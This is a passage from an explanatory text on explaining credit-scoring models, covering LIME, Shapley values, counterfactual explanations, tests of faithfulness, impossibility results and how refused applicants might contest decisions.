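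Neither fit describes the whole model correctly. The wide fit estimates the applicant's risk at 37.5% instead of 45%. The narrow fit is close for the applicant, at 44.8%, but gives a risk of about −20% for somebody with neither problem. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the simple model fits, which would at least reveal such errors.

The choice of parts also limits what the method can explain. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, and the parts are patches of the image, no list of patches can explain the label. Programs usually draw the copies at random, so a second run may produce slightly different weights.

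A rough explanation can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that classified messages from internet discussion groups as about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows not to trust the test result and what to remove from the data.

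LIME is less suitable for refusal letters. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the bank Wells Fargo, aims to explain how a refused applicant differs from an accepted one. The two applicants may differ greatly, and a simple model fitted to cases close to the refused applicant can be badly wrong about the accepted one, as with the risk of −20%.

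### Sharing out a difference

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains from a joint venture among partners when each one's contribution depends on who else has already joined. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to models under the name SHAP. The partners are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and a baseline.

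Let the starting point be a reference applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 5%. One replaces the reference's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, and notes how much the risk rises at each step. Since the order matters, one tries every order and takes the average:

| Order | Missed payments add | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 5 points | 35 points |
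| High debt first | 35 points | 5 points |
| Average | 20 points | 20 points |

These averages are the *Shapley values*. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. In this version, v(S) is the output for a file that has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference's values for the rest. There are 2ⁿ such files, over a billion for 30 features, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

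For the scorecard, the order makes no difference in log-odds, so the Shapley values are the 1.4, 0.6 and 0.4 in the formula. The order does affect contributions measured in percentage points, where the Shapley values are 14.4 for missed payments, 6.5 for debt and 4.4 for time at the address. These add up to the gap between the reference's 3.6% and the applicant's 28.9%.

Shapley values add up to the whole difference, give interchangeable features equal shares, and give nothing to a feature that never changes v. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of such conditions. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME with its usual settings breaks some of them, as it did when its parts added up to 37.5% instead of 45%. They also found the only way of weighting the copies that makes LIME produce Shapley values. This weighting forces the simple model to match the original exactly for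 both the applicant and the reference, so the parts add up to the full 45% (5 + 20 + 20).

But averaging over orders discards information that the applicant may need. Consider a second black box with risks of 5%, 25%, 25% and 45%, in which each problem adds 20 points regardless of the other. Its Shapley values for the applicant are also 20 and 20. If the applicant solved one of the two problems, the first black box would predict a risk of 10% and the applicant would get the loan, but the second would predict 25% and the applicant would not. The applicant cannot tell from the Shapley values whether solving one problem would be enough.

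### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Now suppose the reference is somebody with high debt but no missed payments, and therefore a risk of 10%. The applicant has the same debt, so replacing that value changes nothing. Debt gets 0 points and missed payments get all 35. The bank's letter would then cite only missed payments, whereas in the first comparison it would cite missed payments and debt equally. Both letters would be correct, because they explain different gaps, one from 5% to 45% and the other from 10% to 45%.

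A bank can also use a group of references. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that the result is the average of the comparisons with each reference. If half the group has neither problem and the other half has only high debt, missed payments get 27.5 points and debt gets 10.

Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison group to fit the question, because people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A student who got a B+ wants to know how the essay differed from those that got an A−, not from all essays. They tried this on a model of loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The model gave one high earner a 28% risk of default. When they compared this borrower with all applicants, the explanation gave 10 points to the number of recently opened accounts and none to credit score, income or debt-to-income ratio. When they compared the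 borrower only with accepted applicants, it gave 2 points to credit score, 2 to income and 3 to debt-to-income ratio. The borrower's weaknesses looked normal in the first comparison because it included many people whom the lender would also have refused.

Averages over a group can also hide large differences within it. Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle rental model's prediction of 210 rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day got credit for only 3 of those rentals on average, because large positive and negative amounts had cancelled out, yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

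American rules on refusal notices let a lender compare the applicant with people who only just passed, but the lender must still choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people whom the model had narrowly accepted. Switching from 50 chosen at random to the 50 most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. When they kept the comparison group the same and replaced the fitted model with the true risks, which they knew from the simulation, the leading reason changed for only about 7%.

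One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the random group, the overdue account added 1.87 to the log-odds and the use of credit lowered them by 0.07. Everyone in the similar group had also been late with payments, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, the applicant's use of credit added 1.14 and the overdue account only 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, but neither calculation contains a mistake.

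Nair and colleagues report that lenders often use a reference with nearly the best possible values, but they consider something like the median more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest file that the bank would accept, which would show the applicant the smallest change that would be enough for approval. A reference of all zeros is also common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that zero can be arbitrary. For example, it is a sensible reference for the number of missed payments but an odd one for years at an address.

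*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests choosing a reference with the same unchangeable features as the applicant, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. This helps someone planning a new application, but it would also hide the effect of age from anyone checking for discrimination. A bank can reduce any feature's credit to zero, without reporting any false numbers, by choosing references with the same value for that feature.

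### When two features carry the same information

Shapley values involve another choice that is harder to notice. Suppose a bank's data include income and postcode, but its model uses only income, and outputs a risk of 30% for low earners and 10% for high earners. Half of the applicants are low earners who live in one postcode, and the other half are high earners who live in another.

To compute Shapley values against all applicants, one has to decide what v(S) means when only some of the features are known. One version keeps the known values and fills in the others from applicants picked at random. The technical literature calls it *interventional*. The *conditional* version averages only over applicants who share the known values. For a low earner, the two versions of v(S) are:

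| Known about the applicant | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Postcode only | 20% | 30% |
| Income only | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In the interventional version, the postcode never changes the figure, so income gets all 10 points and the postcode gets none. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the figure to 30% and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5 points even though the model does not use the postcode. The name SHAP can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined it by the conditional version, then proposed assuming that features are independent, which makes it easier to compute and yields the interventional version.

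This can happen even when the features don't match exactly. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company whose hiring model recommends every man and no woman. Every applicant who lifts well is a man, but some of the men don't lift well. For a man who does, the conditional version gives equal credit to his sex and his lifting, so a model that decides purely by sex appears to use lifting ability too.

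Sundararajan and Najmi examined a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, the conditional version gave all ten features equal credit. No two patients shared a value any more, so any single feature was enough to identify the patient and therefore the output. Averaging over patients with similar values can prevent this, but someone then has to decide how similar the values must be.

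The interventional version runs the model on files that no real person could have, such as a low earner's file with the high earners' postcode, and a complicated model may output almost anything for them. Sudjianto and Burakov reduce this problem by replacing a credit card's limit, its balance and the share of the limit in use together, since any two determine the third. The interventional version can also give different explanations for models that agree on every real applicant. A second model that used only the postcode would give each applicant the same risk as the first, but the postcode would now get all the credit.

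*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the aim is to describe the model's calculation or the patterns in the data. A refusal letter seems to need a description of the model's calculation, because American and European law both require an account of what the lender actually used. A letter that blamed the postcode would therefore be wrong. A researcher studying patterns of default in the data may prefer the conditional version.

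### Finding the nearest file with a different result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which describe how different inputs would have changed a prediction instead of assigning each feature a share of it. The two simple counterfactual explanations for the two-feature black box are that the applicant's risk would have been 10% with no missed payments, and that it would also have been 10% without high debt. Either change is enough to get the loan. The EU's Court of Justice has, in effect, suggested giving people this kind of information.

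With more features, a program has to search for a counterfactual. It looks for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output, such as a risk of 20%, and d is the distance between the altered file and the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike in training, the program adjusts the file and keeps the model fixed.

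Somebody has to decide what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. A change therefore counts as large if people rarely differ by that much. This distance also favours changing a few features a lot over changing many slightly, so the result is easier to put into words.

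The choice of distance can change what the letter recommends. On the original scorecard, the applicant needed either one fewer missed payment or a debt ratio of 32% instead of 45%. If the typical deviation is 1 for missed payments and 10 points for the debt ratio, the first change has a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 1.3, so the letter would mention the missed payment. At a bank whose applicants' debt ratios typically deviate by 20 points, the second distance is 0.65, so the letter would mention the debt ratio instead.

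Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance test and their race. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3, a test score of 28 and a below-average prediction. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the nearest file with an average prediction had a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the distance above, the nearest such file had the same grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 33.5. In both files, the student's race also changed from Black to white.

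Such a result shows that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. The model may still use race when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the program may have found that a smaller change to another feature was enough. A single counterfactual can also be useless, for instance if it concerns a fact that is correct and that the applicant cannot change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several.

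The search for the nearest file that gets a different result can also find files that make no sense. For images, it is essentially the same calculation that researchers use to fool neural networks, and it often produces a picture that looks identical to the original but gets a different label, which explains nothing to a person. The search has to be limited to files that could really occur, and for images these are hard to define.

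A counterfactual of this kind also changes some features while holding all the others fixed, which may not be possible in real life. Someone who takes a second job to pay off a debt also changes their income and working hours. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation, partly because a person may want the explanation to check the data for mistakes. If one of the applicant's missed payments belongs to someone else, correcting the record changes only that entry, so the assumption holds in that case.

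### Explanations are statistics too

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that all these explanations are statistics. The mean is a statistic because it reduces a million incomes to one number. LIME's weights, Shapley values and counterfactuals likewise reduce a complicated function to a short list of numbers. They are computed from the model, the case and sometimes the data, and they leave nearly everything out. An error rate is a statistic of a model in the same sense. So someone who objects that AI is "only statistics" and asks for one of these explanations will be given another statistic.

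Statistics are often useful, but a precise formula does not determine what question its result answers. The best-known example is the *p-value*. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 throws, the p-value for the hypothesis that it is fair is about 0.057, because a fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided in 5.7% of such experiments. This is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, although many people, including scientists, take it to be. If the coin came out of somebody's pocket, it is almost certainly fair, despite the low p-value.

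Bordt and colleagues hold that a statistic has an *interpretation* only if it captures an idea that people already have and its connection to that idea is clear. They describe two ways to argue for such a connection. One is to show that several independent attempts to define the idea are equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with definitions of what can be computed. The other is to list the properties that any good definition must have and prove that only one definition has them all.

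They argue that attributions fail the first test because the many methods for measuring feature importance give very different answers. Shapley's proof doesn't settle the matter either, though it looks like an argument of the second kind. As Sundararajan and Najmi point out, the proof singles out one way to share out the values of v(S) but doesn't specify what v should be. That is why 20 and 20, 35 and 0, and 5 points for an unused postcode can all be Shapley values.

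When an explanation comes without a stated interpretation, people supply their own. Some assume that a feature with no credit was irrelevant. But in the comparison with a highly indebted borrower, debt got 0 points even though the applicant would have got the loan without the debt. Others assume that a model is fair if race gets no credit, or that the explanation reveals what causes default in the real world. Bordt and colleagues recommend using fairness measures to answer questions about fairness, because they already exist and have a clear meaning.

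Their verdict on attributions seems slightly too harsh when the bank states which borrower it is comparing the applicant with. "Compared with a borrower who has the same debt and no missed payments, your missed payments account for the whole difference" is clear and true. Attributing 20 points to each factor is harder to defend, because each 20 is an average of 5 and 35, and no change to the applicant's file would move the risk by 20 points.

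Bordt and colleagues count counterfactuals among the explanations that have an interpretation, because it is clear what they claim. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim by running the model once on the altered file. The choice of distance affects which counterfactual the applicant receives, but not whether it is true.

Many researchers instead think that explanations of models should resemble the ones people give of their own behaviour, and should create trust and general understanding. Bordt and colleagues think the resemblance is superficial and that no single statistic can achieve such broad goals. They expect most explanation methods, other than counterfactuals, to help mainly experts. If they are right, a bank should not simply print Shapley values in a letter, but should have someone who understands the reference turn them into a sentence that states the reference.

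*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, likewise concludes that every attribution depends on assumptions, and proposes a checklist for reporting them. The third column below lists the assumptions that matter most to a refused applicant.

| Method | Question it answers | What somebody has to choose | Answer in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
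| LIME | Roughly how does the output change in files much like this one? | The parts, the distance and the width | Missed payments and debt count for 20 to 35 points each |
| Shapley values, interventional | How much does each feature contribute to the gap between this output and the reference's? | The reference person or group | 20 and 20, or 35 and 0; income 10, postcode 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional | How much does learning each feature change the output one would expect? | The data, and which people count as similar | Income 5, postcode 5 |
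| Counterfactual explanation | Which small change to the file would have changed the result? | The target, the distance and the features that may change | No missed payments, or no high debt |

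## Checking whether an explanation is correct and can support a challenge

One can check an explanation against the whole model when a black box has two features, but nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of numbers. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and several popular explanation methods have failed them. Even a faithful explanation may give a refused applicant no grounds for getting the refusal reversed.

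### Scrambling the model

One test is to erase what a model has learned and compute the explanation again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output. The researchers replaced a trained network's numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map after each step. Because this removes what the network has learned, a map that describes that learning ought to change.

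Gradient maps, which show how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps made by guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every layer was random. With integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the signs of the pixels' scores soon had no relation to the original ones, but the bird in the photograph was still easy to make out. A person looking at the map might therefore not have noticed that anything was wrong.

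Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when applied to one of these networks. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, produces similar pictures. People tend to trust a map that highlights the object, but a map of outlines does that for nearly any photograph.

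*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of a working network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and passed the test. Developers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own image classifier, whose maps changed a great deal under the test.

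Testing whether explanations change when the model is scrambled is less informative for a bank. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are all derived from the model's outputs, so scrambling the model will normally change the explanations too. Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way.

### Comparing methods with one another

Another check is to explain the same output with several methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed that a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal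 and another showed that it counted in the applicant's favour.

Methods can disagree even about the scorecard. The gradient shows how much the log-odds change when a feature rises by one unit. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the applicant's own value:

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Years at address | −0.1 | −0.1 |

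One method ranks missed payments first, and the other ranks debt first. Krishna and colleagues proposed six measures of such disagreement. By three of them, the two methods share one of their top two features (50% agreement), have no feature in the same top-two position (0%), and put one of the three possible pairs of features in the same order (33%).

The researchers then applied six methods to models for four datasets. For a neural network trained on the seven features in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to reverse each other's ranking of the features for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered.

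In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Both columns for the scorecard are faithful, but one shows the effect of one more unit and the other shows how much each term adds to the total. Two methods can also share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. A bank would then face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but the training would not show which method answers the applicant's question.

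### Arranging a harmless explanation

A model's owner may also make its explanations wrong on purpose. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations. These methods run the model on altered files, many of which look unlike any real person's, and the owner can train a second model to recognise them. The system then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a non-discriminatory rule to the altered files, so the explanation describes the non-discriminatory rule.

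The discriminatory rule has to work on real files, so an auditor with access to the system could catch it by comparing real applicants who are alike except in, say, ethnicity. An applicant who has only a single letter could not make that comparison.

Sebastian Bordt and three co-authors argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. There is usually no single right method, reference person or distance, so a bank that wants to look good can compute several explanations, all of them true, and send the one it likes best.

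### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a feature's attribution does not in general guarantee how a model's output would change if that feature changed. If an attribution shows that debt added 25 points to the risk, people easily infer that less debt would lower the risk, but it might not.

An applicant can't tell from a feature's Shapley value whether lowering that feature would lower the risk. Suppose a black box uses only the debt ratio and outputs a risk of 5% for a reference person with a ratio of 10%, and 30% for an applicant with a ratio of 45%. The ratio's Shapley value is then the full difference of 25 percentage points. That value is the same whether the risk rises steadily between those two ratios or climbs to 40% at a ratio of 35% and then falls to 30%. In the second case, cutting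 the applicant's ratio from 45% to 40% would raise the risk to about 35%.

The theorem covers attributions that are *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the average output for the reference group. Linear means that if the model is a plain sum of one-feature terms, each feature's share depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose somebody uses such an attribution to judge whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the applicant's value. Let the sensitivity be the probability of recognising a rise, and the specificity the probability of recognising a fall, each for the model on which the judgement does worst. Then

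specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the model and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's and that the reference group includes people outside that range. The class of models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as neural networks are. One can then adjust a model far from the applicant to give the feature any share, without changing how the model behaves near the applicant.

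The scorecard escapes the theorem because it is linear in the log-odds. Gradients escape it for very small changes. So does the obvious remedy of running the model on altered files and looking at the results. Suppose the output can change by at most L when a feature changes by one unit. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, n runs at randomly chosen values within a distance δ will detect a response of size ε with a probability of

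1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a response of 1% and a distance of 5%, five runs give a 92% chance. Testing all combinations of changes to ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions usually mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and changed each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on nearly every task. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but no better than chance on images. An attribution can still correctly explain the difference between two people's outputs. But to find out how paying off a debt would change the output, the bank should change the debt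 in the file and run the model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different theorem, about ranking features by their importance to a model as a whole. When two features carry much the same information, as income and the debt-to-income ratio often do, retraining the model from another random start may change which one it mainly relies on. A ranking then cannot be all three of faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it always puts one of the two features first. If one model relies more on income and the retrained model more on the debt-to-income ratio, a faithful and complete ranking has to put income first for one and the ratio first for the other, so it is not stable. The Lean proof assistant has checked the proof. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

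One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This suits a developer who wants to know which features carry information, but it is wrong for a refusal letter. The law requires the bank to give the reasons for the output of the model it actually used, and the average may not match any of the 25 models.

### A faithful explanation that misleads

Suppose that savings alone determine who defaults, but a bank can see only account balances. A balance consists of savings plus whatever is left of the month's pay. How much is left depends on how long ago payday was, which has nothing to do with default. If the bank also knows the leftover pay, the best model subtracts it:

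savings = balance − leftover pay

Leftover pay therefore gets a weight as large as the balance's but with the opposite sign, although it is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

Two applicants each have €1,500 in their accounts. The first has €1,200 of leftover pay and €300 in savings, and the second has €200 of leftover pay and €1,300 in savings. If the bank refuses the first and explains the refusal by comparison with the second, the explanation will attribute the whole difference to leftover pay. This describes the model accurately, but the applicant might conclude that people who have just been paid are bad risks, and apply again two weeks later. By then the balance will have fallen by as much as the leftover pay, so the model's estimate will be the same. A counterfactual explanation that lowers leftover pay and keeps the balance fixed is also true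 of the model, but the applicant can't bring about that change by waiting.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use an example of this kind, in which the best model adds the noise instead of subtracting it. They report that gradients, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to suppressors. Readable models do this too, because the suppressor has a weight in the formula. That weight is smaller if the noise in the two features matches only partly. If the noise is equally strong in both and has a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −0.8 times that of the informative feature. In medicine, age might be a suppressor for a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that.

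A common test of faithfulness is to remove a feature that was rated as important and see whether the model becomes less accurate. Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressors pass this test. Without leftover pay, for example, the bank can no longer work out the savings, so its predictions become less accurate.

A large weight on sex may mean that the model penalises women, or that it is removing an effect of sex from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods fail to distinguish suppressors from *confounders*, which influence both the outcome and another feature. An auditor looking for discrimination can tell them apart only by studying how the data came about.

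Haufe and colleagues want explanations to credit only features that are statistically associated with the outcome. That is reasonable when a scientist is searching for the causes of a disease, but it would do harm in a refusal letter. A letter that left out leftover pay could not explain why a balance of €1,500 led to a refusal for one person and a loan for another. It would be better to mention the feature and explain how the model uses it.

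*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that a tautological explanation can be perfectly faithful yet contain no information beyond the prediction. An example would be a letter stating that the bank refuses everyone whose file is identical to the applicant's.

### What makes a refusal wrong

To challenge a refusal, the applicant has to show that it was wrong, and it is not obvious what that means for a decision based on a probability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate two standards from what the bank actually does:

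- A decision is *normatively correct* if it fits the fact that the bank wants to know. If the applicant would repay, the normatively correct decision is to lend.
- A decision is *epistemically correct* if it applies the bank's limit to the true default rate among people with the applicant's true features. If 25% of them default and the limit is 20%, refusing is epistemically correct, even for someone who would have repaid.
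- The *actual decision* applies the limit to the model's estimate for the features on record. The estimate may be off, and so may the record.

The applicant has grounds for a challenge if the actual decision departs from either standard. Both standards take the bank's aims and its 20% limit as given, so anyone who thinks the limit itself is unfair needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues chose these standards because people settle most disputes by negotiation, where it helps to appeal to principles the bank already accepts.

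Legal scholars have hoped that people would detect errors by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on the German credit data and found a person whom it refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have accepted for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made people safer. The tree is clearly flawed, but perhaps it should have refused both amounts, in which case the refusal was right and the error lies in the hypothetical approval.

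The proof that this is a general limit uses an invented model. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 equal to their true probability of repaying, and the bank lends if that probability is above 50%. For scores up to 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the score. For higher scores, it falls back towards zero.

| Score | True probability of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
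|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Lend | Lend |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Lend | Lend |

From a counterfactual explanation, the person with 0.20 learns that 0.26 would have been enough. If people this similar deserve the same decision, the wrong decision is the one made about the person with 0.26.

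According to LIME, a higher score would make the estimate worse for the person with a score of 0.60. This contradicts common sense, and the estimates around 0.60 are wrong, but every decision for scores between 0.50 and 0.70 is correct.

An *anchor* is a rule that nearly guarantees the same output for similar files. For the person with a score of 0.55, it might be "any score between 0.25 and 0.75 gets the loan". Anyone who knows that scores below 0.5 are too low can see that the rule is faulty, but the fault affects people with scores like 0.49, and the person with 0.55 got the right decision.

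Even these modest conclusions depend on the common sense being right. A lender may treat otherwise similar 17- and 18-year-olds differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Most models also make errors on cases similar to most people's, so finding one is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong. The German tree is an extreme example. It got about 68% of test cases right, while a rule that called everyone a good risk would have got about 70% right. An applicant who came across the two loan amounts would have had good reason to doubt the whole model, but not proof that this refusal was wrong.

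### Evidence that does justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that a bank should accept by its own standards: errors in the record, conflicts between equally good models, and relevant facts that the model left out.

The clearest case for a challenge is an error in the record. Once the applicant proves that a missed payment belongs to someone else, the scorecard supports the loan, and the bank could keep refusing only by arguing that its model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them run the model on corrected values.

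Predictive multiplicity gives a weaker ground for a challenge. If 70 of 100 equally good scorecards refuse the applicant and the other 30 accept, then 70 are wrong if lending is epistemically correct, and 30 are wrong if refusing is. The bank's way of choosing a scorecard therefore had at least a 30% chance of producing a wrong decision about this person, assuming that the record is right and the bank has no good reason to think its own scorecard is better than the others. The scorecards must be a random sample from the same model-building process, chosen without regard to the applicant, or either side could pick the ones that suit it.

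It is debatable whether this is enough to reverse a refusal. The bank can reply that the majority of scorecards may well be right. The disagreement may be small, with some scorecards at 19% and others at 21%, or large, with some at 5% and others at 50%. A large disagreement seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but less clearly a reason to approve the loan.

The bank may also have missed relevant evidence. A student accused of cheating can produce dated drafts and handwritten notes, and a sensible teacher will take them into account. Similarly, the applicant might show that one payment was late because of a month in hospital. The scorecard's three features may have justified the refusal, but it could still be wrong given all the evidence.

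Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that the best possible model with an extra feature makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best possible model without it. Their proof works for a bank that refuses loans when the risk of default is above 50%, but not for one that sets the limit at 20%. Suppose that 15 of 100 borrowers would default. A bank with the 20% limit that knows nothing else lends to all of them and makes 15 wrong decisions. It then learns of a feature that divides them into two groups of 50, with 13 defaulters in the first and 2 in the second. Now it refuses the first group, wrongly in 37 cases, and lends to the second, wrongly in 2, so it makes 39 wrong decisions. But if a default counts four times as much as the refusal of a good borrower, the weighted total of errors falls from 60 to 45. Extra evidence therefore serves the bank's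 aims, but it can lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

In practice, a bank rarely has a model that includes hospital stays, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the hospital stay matters. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence, including information about conflicting models. This is a proposed reading of the regulation, and it would require banks to send refused applicants considerably more than they do now.

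### Counterfactual explanations as evidence

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactual explanations, but they set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if a person can obtain evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. The refusal of 1,344 marks and the approval of 1,382 would probably be useful by that standard, because together they show a serious possibility of error without proving one.

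Their best argument for counterfactual explanations concerns discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs and was rejected after taking personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed evidence that the test had picked up his disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work. No counterfactual explanation could supply that evidence. If the employer may not use a feature at all, such as race, then "you would have got an interview if you were white" may be sufficient by itself.

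Programs that search for recourse are unlikely to produce an explanation that supports a discrimination claim, because they look for things a person can change, such as debt or work experience, while the features that matter in a discrimination case are mostly ones that people can't change. Checking those features also takes many tests, because changing one at a time isn't enough. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With three yes-or-no features there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with six there are 63.

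Counterfactual explanations can also help a person show that a sound general pattern does not apply to them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The explanation helps him only because he knows this, and many people in his position would not know it.

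Counterfactual explanations are least efficient when the record contains errors. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant whose record wrongly lists two missed payments. A letter explaining that fewer missed payments would have changed the decision might lead the applicant to question the count, but an equally true letter about the debt ratio wouldn't reveal the mistake. A bank that doesn't want to reopen the case can send the letter about debt, a practice the literature calls *explanation hacking*.

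Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions themselves, with help from a case worker who knows what is worth asking. The bank then no longer chooses the explanation. The limit is necessary because answers reveal the model and possibly other people's data. The scorecard has four fitted numbers, so four well-chosen questions would be enough to reconstruct it if the answers gave exact risks. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" would each reveal much less. If a bank publishes its scorecard, the answers reveal nothing new about it.

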